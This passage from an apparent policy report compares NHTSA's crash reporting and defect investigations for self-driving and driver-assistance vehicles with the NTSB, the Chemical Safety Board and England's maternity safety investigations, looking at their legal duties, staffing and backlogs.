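The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can demand evidence without a company's agreement, whereas METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves wholly or in part. It can also open an investigation and eventually seek to force a recall. It has probably been doing this longer than any other body that oversees AI-controlled systems. But it can choose which reports to follow up, and it investigates very few.

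### The reporting order

A Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, is designed to do all the driving, at least in some conditions. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed back control just before impact.

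The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They bind only the companies the order names. There are 106, including carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the details. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

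The 2025 amendment relaxed several thresholds and deadlines:

| Crash | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| The crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days, and only if a vehicle struck the person |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
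| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems; no longer enough on its own for Level 2 |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly, if property damage exceeds $1,000, or if there is less damage but the vehicle crashed alone or hit something |

A robotaxi operator no longer has to report a crash in which another car rolls into its stationary robotaxi and does $400 of damage, but it still has to report one in which the robotaxi rolls into the other car and does the same damage.

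NHTSA explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The campaign group Consumer Reports was glad that the order survived but objected to its new exemptions. It also criticised the department in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* for missing a chance to deal with under-reporting.

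Reporting takes little time. NHTSA estimates that it will take about two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year across the whole industry, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

Some reports have nevertheless arrived very late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). Most of these reports had been due within one or five days. Tesla attributed the delay to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA's opening document (2025).

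The order runs until April 2028. The agency has announced plans to propose a rule that would make the reporting duty permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. After public comment in 2026, the agency decided to leave the order unchanged for now.

### From report to recall

NHTSA staff first screen each report to decide whether they need to know more. If they do, the agency can order the company to answer specific questions.

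In May 2026 this kind of screening led to an investigation of Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. Its vehicles had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the start of December, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Federal investigators reviewed video of every crash and saw the cars move into neighbouring lanes or vehicles, fail to slow down behind other cars and hit stationary objects, each time with a human monitor on board. Only one crash allegedly caused an injury, which was minor, and none of the 16 would have looked very alarming by itself.

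NHTSA opens Special Crash Investigations into a few crashes. For each one, a team reconstructs the crash in detail, often by inspecting the vehicle and the scene. This is the agency's nearest equivalent to a safety investigation because it aims to learn about new technology, not to penalise anyone. According to InsideEVs' *NHTSA Is Currently Investigating 18 Cases Involving Autopilot*, NHTSA selects "over 100 crashes per year", involving vehicles of all kinds.

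NHTSA's crash investigations can take years to produce findings. By June 2021 the agency had opened special investigations into 30 Tesla crashes since 2016, but had published reports on only two and ruled out Autopilot in three, according to a Reuters account in Claims Journal. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the programme's procedures in July 2025, and three of the resulting recommendations were still open in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety* (2026).

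NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for faults that many vehicles share. It usually starts with a *preliminary evaluation* of how often a problem occurs and how much harm it does. In November 2026, for example, it opened one on 1.2 million Ford Explorers after eight complaints from owners and four reports from the manufacturer about burns from side airbags, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026).

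If the evidence points to a defect, the office can begin an *engineering analysis*, which may include running tests, studying failure rates and examining dismantled parts. It must take this step before it can seek to compel a recall (ARY News, *US says some older Ford cars, SUVs pose unreasonable safety risks*, 2026), but a manufacturer can recall its vehicles voluntarily at any point. After a recall, the office can open a *recall query* to check whether the remedy worked.

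A defect investigation is more like an enforcement investigation than a safety investigation, because its purpose is to decide whether a vehicle has a defect that the law requires its maker to fix. It can end without explaining any particular crash, and it doesn't need a crash to begin. In October 2026, for example, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage.

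### How many reports lead to an investigation

NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on automated driving systems, or 9,129 in total. If all of the roughly 100 annual Special Crash Investigations concerned these vehicles, they would cover about 1.1% of the reports.

The real share is probably much smaller. In June 2021 NHTSA had special investigations into 36 driver-assistance crashes, 30 of them involving Teslas, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Investigation Eyes Tesla Crashes* (2021). The Tesla cases went back to 2016, which suggests about seven investigations a year, or fewer than one for every thousand reports that NHTSA now expects. The agency may have opened more per year since then, but it would need to open more than ten times as many to reach 1%.

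Defect investigations add little to the count. *Open for Business*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that NHTSA opened 28 between mid-March and the end of November 2025, or about 40 a year. These involved all sorts of vehicles and faults, and not all will reach an engineering analysis. Even if all 40 did, and each began with a different automated vehicle crash, the two programmes together would cover only 1.5% of expected reports.

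The forecast of 9,129 may be too high. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes with an automated driving system in use over the four years to June 2025, an average of about 370 a year. The number has since grown. The Dallas Observer gives NHTSA's counts for 2026 as 118 in January, 88 in February and 31 in March. January's rate would produce about 1,400 crashes a year, a quarter of the forecast for such crashes. If NHTSA received that many reports, plus the Level 2 reports it expects, the highest estimate of the share investigated would rise from 1.5% to 2.7%.

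However, one defect investigation can examine many crashes. Ten investigations the size of the Avride one would cover 160 crashes, about 11% of a year's crashes involving automated driving systems at January's rate.

NHTSA selects in this way because its legal task is to find safety defects, not to explain every crash. It searches the reports for common patterns that may indicate a defect and prioritizes the problems that seem riskiest. It also applies stricter reporting rules to automated driving systems because they have more control over the vehicle. When commenters proposed changes in 2026, the agency answered that the order already gave it enough information to decide when to investigate further, without unduly burdening companies.

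Looking for patterns across crash reports is a sensible way to use a small staff, because a flaw in software that runs on thousands of cars will usually show up more than once. It is less suited to rare but grave failures, which might appear in a single report. NHTSA sometimes acts on one crash. It opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

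### Staffing and delays

NHTSA's budget does not show how many people work in the Office of Defects Investigation. The nearest figure is for the vehicle safety account, which also pays for rule-making and research. According to NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, that account funded the equivalent of 484 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 and 390 in 2026, a fall of about a fifth. The request for 2027 is 368, but the further drop is an accounting change, since 30 posts are moving to a central departmental fund. Across the whole agency, the number of staff fell from 782 to 590 between 2025 and 2026.

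Staff losses at NHTSA began in February 2025, when the agency laid off 4% of its employees (Laing, *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*, 2025). By July, 27.8% of employees had left by accepting offers to resign, according to a question from Senator Maria Cantwell in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025).

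NHTSA's automated vehicle team had about seven members before staff cuts removed three of them in February 2025, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. One of the dismissed engineers said that the number of people in the federal government who could adequately understand the safety case for Tesla's vehicles was now "almost nonexistent". Cantwell later said that the automation office had four people at one point that year, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. NHTSA said in June 2025 that it was enlarging the office and still had enough staff for all its safety-critical work, according to Carrier Management (2025).

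NHTSA kept opening cases despite the cuts. The 28 investigations Sidley counted were up from 21 in the same months of 2024. Finishing them on time is harder, and was already a problem when the agency had more staff.

The agency aims to complete a preliminary evaluation within 120 days and an engineering analysis within a year. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) audited a sample of investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021. Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA on Deadline Failures* reports that 33 of the 35 investigations missed their targets. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that 26 of the 27 from 2018 and 2019 were late, which leaves seven of the eight from 2021, after the agency had introduced new procedures.

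The office also failed to follow its own procedures for evaluating risk in all eight of the 2021 cases, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes*. This weakens the argument for selecting by risk, which depends on staff assessing the risk properly. The auditors at the DOT Office of Inspector General did credit the office, in their own summary, with better data systems and a better process for assessing defects.

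A driver-assistance system can remain under investigation long after a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot. Fourteen months later NHTSA was still investigating whether the recall was adequate, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (2025). It was also investigating 2.4 million vehicles with Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, a case it had opened in October 2024 after four reported collisions, including a fatal crash in 2023.

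### Waymo and the school buses

In 2025 NHTSA investigated reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop arms were out. The reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that passes a bus without hitting anyone, and the agency had to learn of these incidents in other ways.

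Waymo responded with a software update, which it finished installing on 17 November 2025, and filed a formal recall afterwards, on 10 December. The fix was much faster than in an ordinary car recall, where owners might wait months for a garage to replace a part.

The update did not solve the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after 17 November, according to Anews. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, opened its own inquiry in early 2026. On 6 November 2026, 354 days after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and investigate why the violations continued.

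The original investigation led to a recall, the usual measure of success, but NHTSA still has to establish why robotaxis with the updated software kept passing stopped buses. A company can change its software before outsiders understand the fault, and a regulator whose main remedy is a recall may then have less reason to keep looking for the cause.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 miles an hour. About three weeks later, Waymo announced a recall of up to 3,791 vehicles, with updated maps and tighter weather limits. Less than two weeks after that, it suspended service in six cities because two more of its cars had stopped in floodwater in Atlanta.

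### What the other reports can show

For most crashes, the public record is a form that the company filled in. It gives the month, the vehicle, the road conditions, what the car hit and a short narrative. The company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that anyone trying to work out the cause would want: the narrative, the version of the driving software, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

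The forms are still useful for finding patterns. NHTSA analysts sorted the 1,493 crashes of automated driving systems by type and by what the car was doing beforehand, such as turning or standing still. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) presents the results as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

The crash reports do not show which system is safest. Companies don't have to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A large fleet will tend to have more crashes than a small one even if its cars drive better.

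The amount of data a car records also affects the number of crashes reported. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. Robotaxi operators generally learn of a crash quickly and in detail. Most cars with Level 2 systems are privately owned, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash or may not know that the system was on. A carmaker that collects little data could therefore look safer than one that collects a lot.

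The order also doesn't require a company to investigate a crash. The company must report what it has heard, verified or not, and send an update if it receives new information, but it doesn't have to seek that information. If NHTSA doesn't follow up, an incomplete first report may be the only account of the crash.

Reports that nobody follows up can also contain evidence of a fatal defect. According to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015), NHTSA had information by 2007 indicating that a faulty ignition switch had contributed to fatal accidents in General Motors cars, but General Motors did not recall them until 2014. The inspector general attributed part of the delay to weaknesses in four processes NHTSA carries out before opening an investigation.

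## The US transport and chemical accident boards

Two federal bodies smaller than NHTSA, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), look for the causes of accidents and recommend changes. Neither can fine a company, recall a product or write a rule. NHTSA, by contrast, can seek a recall but doesn't have to explain why any particular crash happened. The law requires both boards to investigate every accident of certain kinds. The NTSB meets that duty in aviation by keeping most of its investigations short. The CSB, with about a tenth of the staff, investigates only the worst accidents.

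### The NTSB's legal duty

Congress created the NTSB within the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it independent in 1974 and authorised it to evaluate the government's transport safety agencies. The president nominates the five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party, and at least three must have relevant technical expertise.

Chapter 11 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the NTSB a different duty for each kind of transport. The staff numbers below come from the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) and are full-time equivalents for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025.

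| Transport | What the NTSB must investigate | Staff of the responsible office |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Every accident | 118 |
| Railways | Accidents with a death or substantial property damage, and most passenger train accidents | 45, shared with pipelines |
| Pipelines | Accidents with a death, substantial property damage or significant environmental harm | 45, shared with railways |
| Shipping | Major marine casualties | 22 |
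| Roads | Only the crashes it selects | 33 |

The board can also take up other transport accidents that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem.

The NTSB must establish the probable cause of every aviation accident, but the statute requires it to investigate "in detail the Board prescribes", so it decides how much work to put into each one. Without that phrase, it would need a much larger staff or would violate the statute every year.

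The board's powers are the same for a small accident as for a large one. Its investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records, subpoena witnesses and take flight recorders. They can demand the design data they need to run their own simulations, and only the board decides how to test the wreckage and who may watch. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft risks ten years in prison.

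NTSB investigations usually take priority over those of other federal agencies. If the Attorney General concludes that someone may have caused the accident deliberately, the FBI takes the lead, though the board can continue its own investigation.

### Help from the companies under investigation

The NTSB can't employ an expert on every aircraft, engine and air traffic system. It therefore uses a party system, in which experts from the manufacturer, the airline and other organisations with relevant knowledge work under the board's control.

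In a major investigation, the NTSB forms groups for subjects such as engines, maintenance and human performance. An NTSB specialist chairs each group and writes a factual report for the public docket, the file of evidence the board publishes. The specialists also write the analysis on which the board bases its findings. Under the party agreement, only the NTSB may release information about the investigation. Other government agencies can take part, but the statute excludes them from the decision on probable cause.

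A weakness of this arrangement is that the manufacturer, whose engineers know best where to look for a fault, may prefer that nobody finds it. Featherston and Sterman reported in *Fly By* that the board's reliance on outside help had raised doubts about its independence. They opened with Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 that lost a door plug (the panel that fills an unused doorway) soon after take-off in January 2024.

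In that investigation, the NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers adequately, and also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. The board's willingness to criticise both the manufacturer and the regulator is some reassurance, but one case can't show that companies never steer an investigation.

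A company in an NTSB investigation cannot limit the investigation's scope or redact the report, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face investigation. The NTSB's investigation can therefore be independent even when the company's engineers do some of the work.

Companies also have reason to cooperate because litigants can't use any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages. The statute also bars the board from publishing the audio of cockpit voice recordings. A litigant can obtain a recording only if a judge first examines the available transcript in private and decides that a fair trial requires the audio.

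These protections fall short of a full safe space. The statute makes the board's records public, with exceptions such as trade secrets. A lawyer suing an airline can't show a jury the NTSB's conclusion, but can read the evidence behind it and hire an expert who may well reach the same one. The ban also covers only civil claims for damages, so it does little to reassure an employee who fears prosecution.

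### Four depths of investigation

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Classification* divides the work into four classes:

| Class | Team | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large team that usually spends considerable time at the scene | Very significant accidents, generally involving airliners or other commercial flights; the members may debate the findings in public |
| 2 | A large team | Broad inquiries, for instance into very complex systems, several organisations or poor control of risks |
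| 3 | A lead investigator, with specialists if necessary; sometimes entirely remote | The underlying causes of the accident |
| 4 | A lead investigator, generally working remotely | Only the actions and conditions directly related to the accident; report due within six months |

Investigators choose a class after an initial look at the facts, and can change it if they find a wider problem. The board explains that many accidents have similar causes, so a detailed investigation of each would often teach nothing new. Nearly all accidents in crop-spraying and other agricultural flying, for example, are Class 3 or 4, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*.

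In fiscal 2025 the NTSB opened 1,185 domestic aviation investigations. It issued 1,182 aviation reports that only determined a probable cause, and six that identified safety issues and led to a total of 44 recommendations. About one report in 200 led to a recommendation.

A report can be thorough without making recommendations. When the landing gear of a Boeing 737 collapsed in Santa Ana, California, in 2023, investigators traced the failure to a single pin. Maintenance workers had ground it too heavily, and the heat had damaged the metal, which later cracked. The board published that cause but made no recommendations.

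Most NTSB inquiries are small. The board often assigns a regional case, typically a private or training flight, to one investigator. Across all kinds of transport, its investigators travelled to the scene in 242 domestic cases in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, so it sends investigators to the scene in fewer than one in five.

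The aviation office spent $39.7 million in fiscal 2025, or about $33,500 for each domestic investigation it opened, and it opened about ten of these for every member of staff. The same staff also assisted with 455 foreign investigations, so they had less time for each domestic case than these figures suggest. The board's laboratories and lawyers have separate budgets, so the spending figure does not include their work.

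The short investigations are more useful when compared with each other. In September 2025, after reviewing several completed investigations, the NTSB recommended changes to the upkeep of two old Cessna models because fatigue cracks could cause their landing gear to collapse. The board also compared several crashes of small aircraft made by Van's and found that pilots had flown them faster than their maximum safe speed, which made the aircraft shake until they broke apart. NHTSA also looks for patterns, but mostly in forms that companies have filled in, whereas the NTSB can compare causes that its own investigators have established.

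#### Delegation to the FAA

The NTSB doesn't do all the fieldwork itself. The statute lets it ask the Secretary of Transportation to investigate an accident and report the facts. Since 1977 a standing request has allowed the FAA, which is part of the Department of Transportation, to do this for certain aviation accidents. The board still determines the probable cause, and under Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations the investigation remains the NTSB's rather than a joint one.

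Delegation saves the board work but makes it somewhat less independent. The FAA can take action against a pilot's licence, so a pilot who talks to an FAA inspector is talking to someone from an enforcement agency. The FAA may also have contributed to the accident through poor oversight or an air traffic controller's mistake. The statute rules out delegation if anyone has alleged that the government acted wrongly or failed to act, but at the start of an investigation nobody may know enough to make the allegation.

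### The midair collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River. The airliner was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The NTSB's investigation took about a year. Salvage crews supervised by board staff pulled the helicopter out of the river on 6 February, and specialists examined the flight recorders. By 7 March the investigators had established that a helicopter route near the airport passed too close to the path of aircraft using one of its runways. Before completing its final report, the board sent the FAA two urgent recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

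In the summer the board held a three-day public hearing, where witnesses gave 33 hours of sworn testimony. Investigators also simulated what would have happened if the airliner had carried ADS-B In, a system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns pilots of nearby traffic. The crew would have received alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision.

The members held their final meeting around the first anniversary of the crash. By then the board had published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, and the investigation ended with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB (2026).

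The NTSB couldn't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation may refuse a recommendation made to the department, but must answer each one within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. In February 2026 the board told Congress that it couldn't support the ALERT Act, a bill drafted in response to the collision, because the bill wouldn't fully carry out the board's recommendations. For example, the bill didn't require ADS-B In on all aircraft in the airspace where they must already broadcast their positions.

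The NTSB's record suggests that recipients usually act on its recommendations. The board has issued 15,682 since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Another 1,143 were open at the end of September 2025.

The NTSB could not afford to investigate every accident like this. In fiscal 2025 it spent $302,871 just helping India investigate the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad, about nine times what its aviation office spent per domestic case. The board has an emergency fund of about $2 million for extraordinary costs, but between 2000 and 2025 it drew on it for only one accident, an airliner crash in New York in 2001.

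### Staff, speed and backlog

The NTSB's budget has grown much faster than its staff. In fiscal 2006 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $76.7 million, according to *National Transportation Safety Board* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By fiscal 2025 the budget had nearly doubled to $145 million, without adjusting for inflation, but the board ended that year with 416 employees. About three quarters of the budget goes to pay and benefits.

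Congress had directed the board to employ 445 people. It reached that number in fiscal 2024, before retirements, other departures and a government-wide hiring freeze. About a quarter of its employees will be eligible to retire within a year, and Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, has warned that departures could reduce its staff to well below 400. The president has requested $187 million for fiscal 2027, which would again pay for 445 employees, but $42 million of that is a one-time sum for moving the headquarters.

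Replacing experienced investigators is slow because the board needs people with particular technical expertise and work experience, so it can't simply hire more staff in the month after a large accident and let them go when the work is done.

The transport board's average investigation took 19 months in 2016 and 22 months in 2020, according to Government Executive (2023), citing GAO. GAO acknowledged that new technology and more transport were straining the board, but criticised how it planned its work and tracked its progress. The board could therefore probably have avoided some of the delay with the staff it had.

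In September 2023 the NTSB expected to clear a backlog of nearly 450 late investigations by the end of the month, according to the trade magazine Safety+Health. It had hired a record number of people that year, and its workforce was expected to reach 433, up 9.1% over four years. The number of rail, pipeline and hazardous materials investigators had grown by almost half.

The board has since roughly kept pace with new cases. It adopted 1,436 investigation reports in 2025, 18% more than in 2024 and somewhat more than the number of new domestic cases it expects in a year. Homendy told a House committee in 2025 that the board had almost 1,250 active investigations, according to Ewing. With about 1,300 new cases a year, that would imply an average of roughly a year per case, much shorter than in 2020. But some cases take much longer. At the end of September 2025, the board was still investigating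 a hard landing in Georgia from two years earlier.

By law, if the NTSB hasn't finished a report within two years of an accident, it must explain why to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days until it finishes. It must also give Congress an annual list of the accidents it was required to investigate but didn't. The list in its report for 2025 is about 20 pages long. It covers pipeline, railway and transit accidents but has no table for aviation. It includes many freight train accidents in which nobody died but the damage exceeded the reporting limit.

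### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress was dissatisfied with how existing agencies investigated major chemical accidents, so in 1990 it created the CSB, modelled on the NTSB. The board began work in 1998. According to Mondaq's summary, the Clean Air Act requires the board to investigate accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. As written, this duty is nearly as broad as the NTSB's in aviation, because the Act makes no exception for routine or familiar accidents.

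The CSB also has a strict reporting rule, which dates from 2020 (40 CFR Part 1604). The owner or operator of a site has eight hours to report an accidental release that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or causes at least $1 million in damage. New York will give AI developers 72 hours, and California gives them 15 days in most cases.

Unlike the board, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly check whether a company broke existing rules. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the CSB attributed the leak to poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance. An inspector with a list of regulations might have missed some of these causes, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical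 disasters* (2026), which quotes Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official. Barab also credits the board's recommendations with much of the industry's progress on safety.

The CSB does this with a budget of about $14 million and just over 40 employees, according to TribLive. It had around 50 at its height. Its budget has been flat since 2023, so inflation has reduced what it can do, according to former members cited in Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*.

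#### The backlog and the accidents outside it

The CSB's backlog grew during President Trump's first term and included cases from as far back as 2016. The board announced in December 2023 that it had cleared the entire backlog, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

A shortage of investigators may not have been the only cause. The CSB is supposed to have five members, who approve its reports, and only one new member joined during that first term. With too few members, a report can wait for approval after the investigators have finished, and hiring more engineers would not fix that delay. The problem could return, because three of the five seats were vacant at the end of May 2026, according to Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*.

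The backlog included only accidents that the CSB had opened investigations into, so clearing it also did not mean that the board had investigated every accident within its mandate. The number of qualifying accidents it has passed over is therefore much harder to establish, and the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* does not report it.

The CSB has probably left many serious accidents uninvestigated. Before 2026 it had investigated only one accident in Washington State, a 2010 refinery explosion in Anacortes that killed seven people, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). Very likely at least one other chemical release in the state has put someone in hospital since 1998. In West Virginia, which has a long industrial corridor, the board has opened eight investigations since 2008, fewer than one every two years.

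#### Attempts to abolish it

President Trump has proposed closing the CSB in six budgets, starting in 2017, and Congress has refused each time it has completed a budget. For fiscal 2026, the White House again requested no funding for the agency. Congress provided $14 million in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

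The administration then requested no funding for the CSB for fiscal 2027. It argues that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA, and told OPB (2026), a public broadcaster in Oregon, that it considers the board unconstitutional. The duplication claim is weak, since those agencies look for violations while the CSB looks for the causes of accidents. Chemical companies have more to fear from inspectors than from the CSB, and their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, has lobbied to keep the board.

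A House subcommittee proposed a smaller cut, to about $8.2 million. On 26 May 2026, a tank ruptured at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day. On 3 June, the full House Appropriations Committee approved $14 million for fiscal 2027. The funding still needed the agreement of both houses and the president.

The board was still operating in late November, almost two months into the fiscal year for which the White House had requested no money. It renewed a warning that chemical plants need valves that workers can close from a safe distance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). The board had linked the lack of these valves to three disasters in 2019, and its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA about them had been open for more than two years.

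The NTSB has had less political trouble, although it also has a vacant seat, and two of its four members were serving on expired terms in April 2026. Its statute lets members stay until a successor takes over, so an expired term doesn't by itself leave the board with too few members to approve a report.

### What comes from the duty and what from the staff

The NTSB's aviation and road offices make a useful comparison because they work for the same board with the same powers, but only the aviation office has to investigate every accident in its field. In fiscal 2025 the board issued 46 recommendations on aviation and 45 on roads. The road office had little more than a quarter of the aviation office's staff, so it produced about three and a half times as many recommendations per employee.

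The number of recommendations is a crude measure of success, and the aviation staff have other duties, including those 455 foreign cases. But the difference gives some idea of the burden of investigating every accident. Investigators who can choose their cases will prefer those likely to lead to a change, while the aviation office must also investigate cases such as a private pilot's bad landing on a clear day.

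In return, the country gets an official probable cause for every civil aircraft accident, including those too small to attract attention. The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, so it may never look at one that turns out to be the first sign of a new fault. It was not required to open its inquiry into how Waymo's robotaxis behave around school buses.

The railway and pipeline office shows that a duty to investigate achieves little without enough people. Congress requires the office to investigate many accidents, and the ones it hasn't investigated fill those 20 pages. The duty does at least make the board account publicly for these accidents, which nobody expects it to do for the road crashes it doesn't investigate. The CSB's broad mandate has had even less effect on coverage, because its roughly 40 people can't investigate every chemical release that puts a worker in hospital,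 however quickly companies report them.

Aviation also suits a universal duty to investigate, because the number of accidents is fairly manageable, many have familiar causes, and the board can settle the simplest from a desk. If each one required as much work as the Washington collision, 118 people could not come close to investigating them all. The NTSB has no such duty for road crashes, so it could use extra staff either to investigate more of them or to spend longer on the same few.

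## Maternity investigations in England

In England, outside investigators examine almost every case in which a woman dies during pregnancy or soon after it, or a full-term baby dies or may have suffered severe brain injury around the time of birth. They complete about 600 investigations a year. Until 2023 the organisation that employed them also ran a second programme, which investigated a few selected subjects from the rest of health care. We can therefore compare a mandatory programme with a selective one in the same health service.

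### One organisation, two programmes

In April 2016 a parliamentary committee called for legislation to create an investigator for health care accidents. The government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch that year without legislation, and the Branch began work in April 2017, according to a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021). Its founders modelled it on accident investigators in other industries. A bill to give it a statutory basis failed because of the 2019 general election.

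The Branch launched its maternity programme in April 2018. Within a year the programme covered every NHS trust that provided maternity care. An NHS trust is a public body that runs hospitals in the National Health Service.

The two programmes separated on 1 October 2023. The maternity programme became Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations (MNSI) and moved into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects health care providers and can prosecute them. The selective programme went to a new public body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which Parliament created through the Health and Care Act 2022.

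| | MNSI | HSSIB |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Every referred case that meets the criteria, if the family consents | Subjects it chooses, in NHS or private care |
| Legal basis | Directions from ministers | An Act of Parliament |
| Who receives the report | The family and the trust | The public |
| Who receives most recommendations | Individual trusts | National organisations |
| Statutory safe space | No | Yes |

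### Which cases qualify

A trust must refer a case to MNSI if it has one of four outcomes:

- a woman dies during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, other than by suicide;
- a baby who was alive when labour began is stillborn;
- a baby dies within a week of birth;
- a baby shows signs of a potential severe brain injury within a week of birth.

The criteria for babies cover only those born after labour at 37 weeks or later. This excludes premature babies, who are more likely to die for reasons unrelated to their care during labour.

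More than half of the qualifying referrals concern potential brain injuries. One sign of a potential injury is that doctors cooled the baby, a treatment that limits brain damage after a lack of oxygen. Some of these babies turn out to be unharmed, so MNSI looks at brain scan results. If the scan shows no severe injury and neither the trust nor the family has concerns, MNSI does not investigate.

This rule saves a lot of work, but a scan can be misleading. MNSI closed one family's case after the baby's first scan, but a later scan provided more evidence. MNSI now gets an independent review of the scan when necessary.

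In the year to March 2025, trusts made 887 referrals, according to MNSI's *Annual Report 2024/2025*. MNSI judged that 744 met its criteria and investigated 618 of them, or 83%. The other 126 included babies without a severe injury, families who refused to share medical records, and some cases that turned out not to qualify. Coverage of confirmed serious cases was therefore probably higher than 83%, but extra investigators could not have covered the cases where families refused.

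### From referral to report

If a baby needs cooling after a difficult labour, for example, the trust refers the case to MNSI, which tries to contact the trust within two working days. Once the trust confirms that the parents are willing to talk, MNSI tries to reach them within five working days. If the parents do not then agree to share their medical records, the investigation ends.

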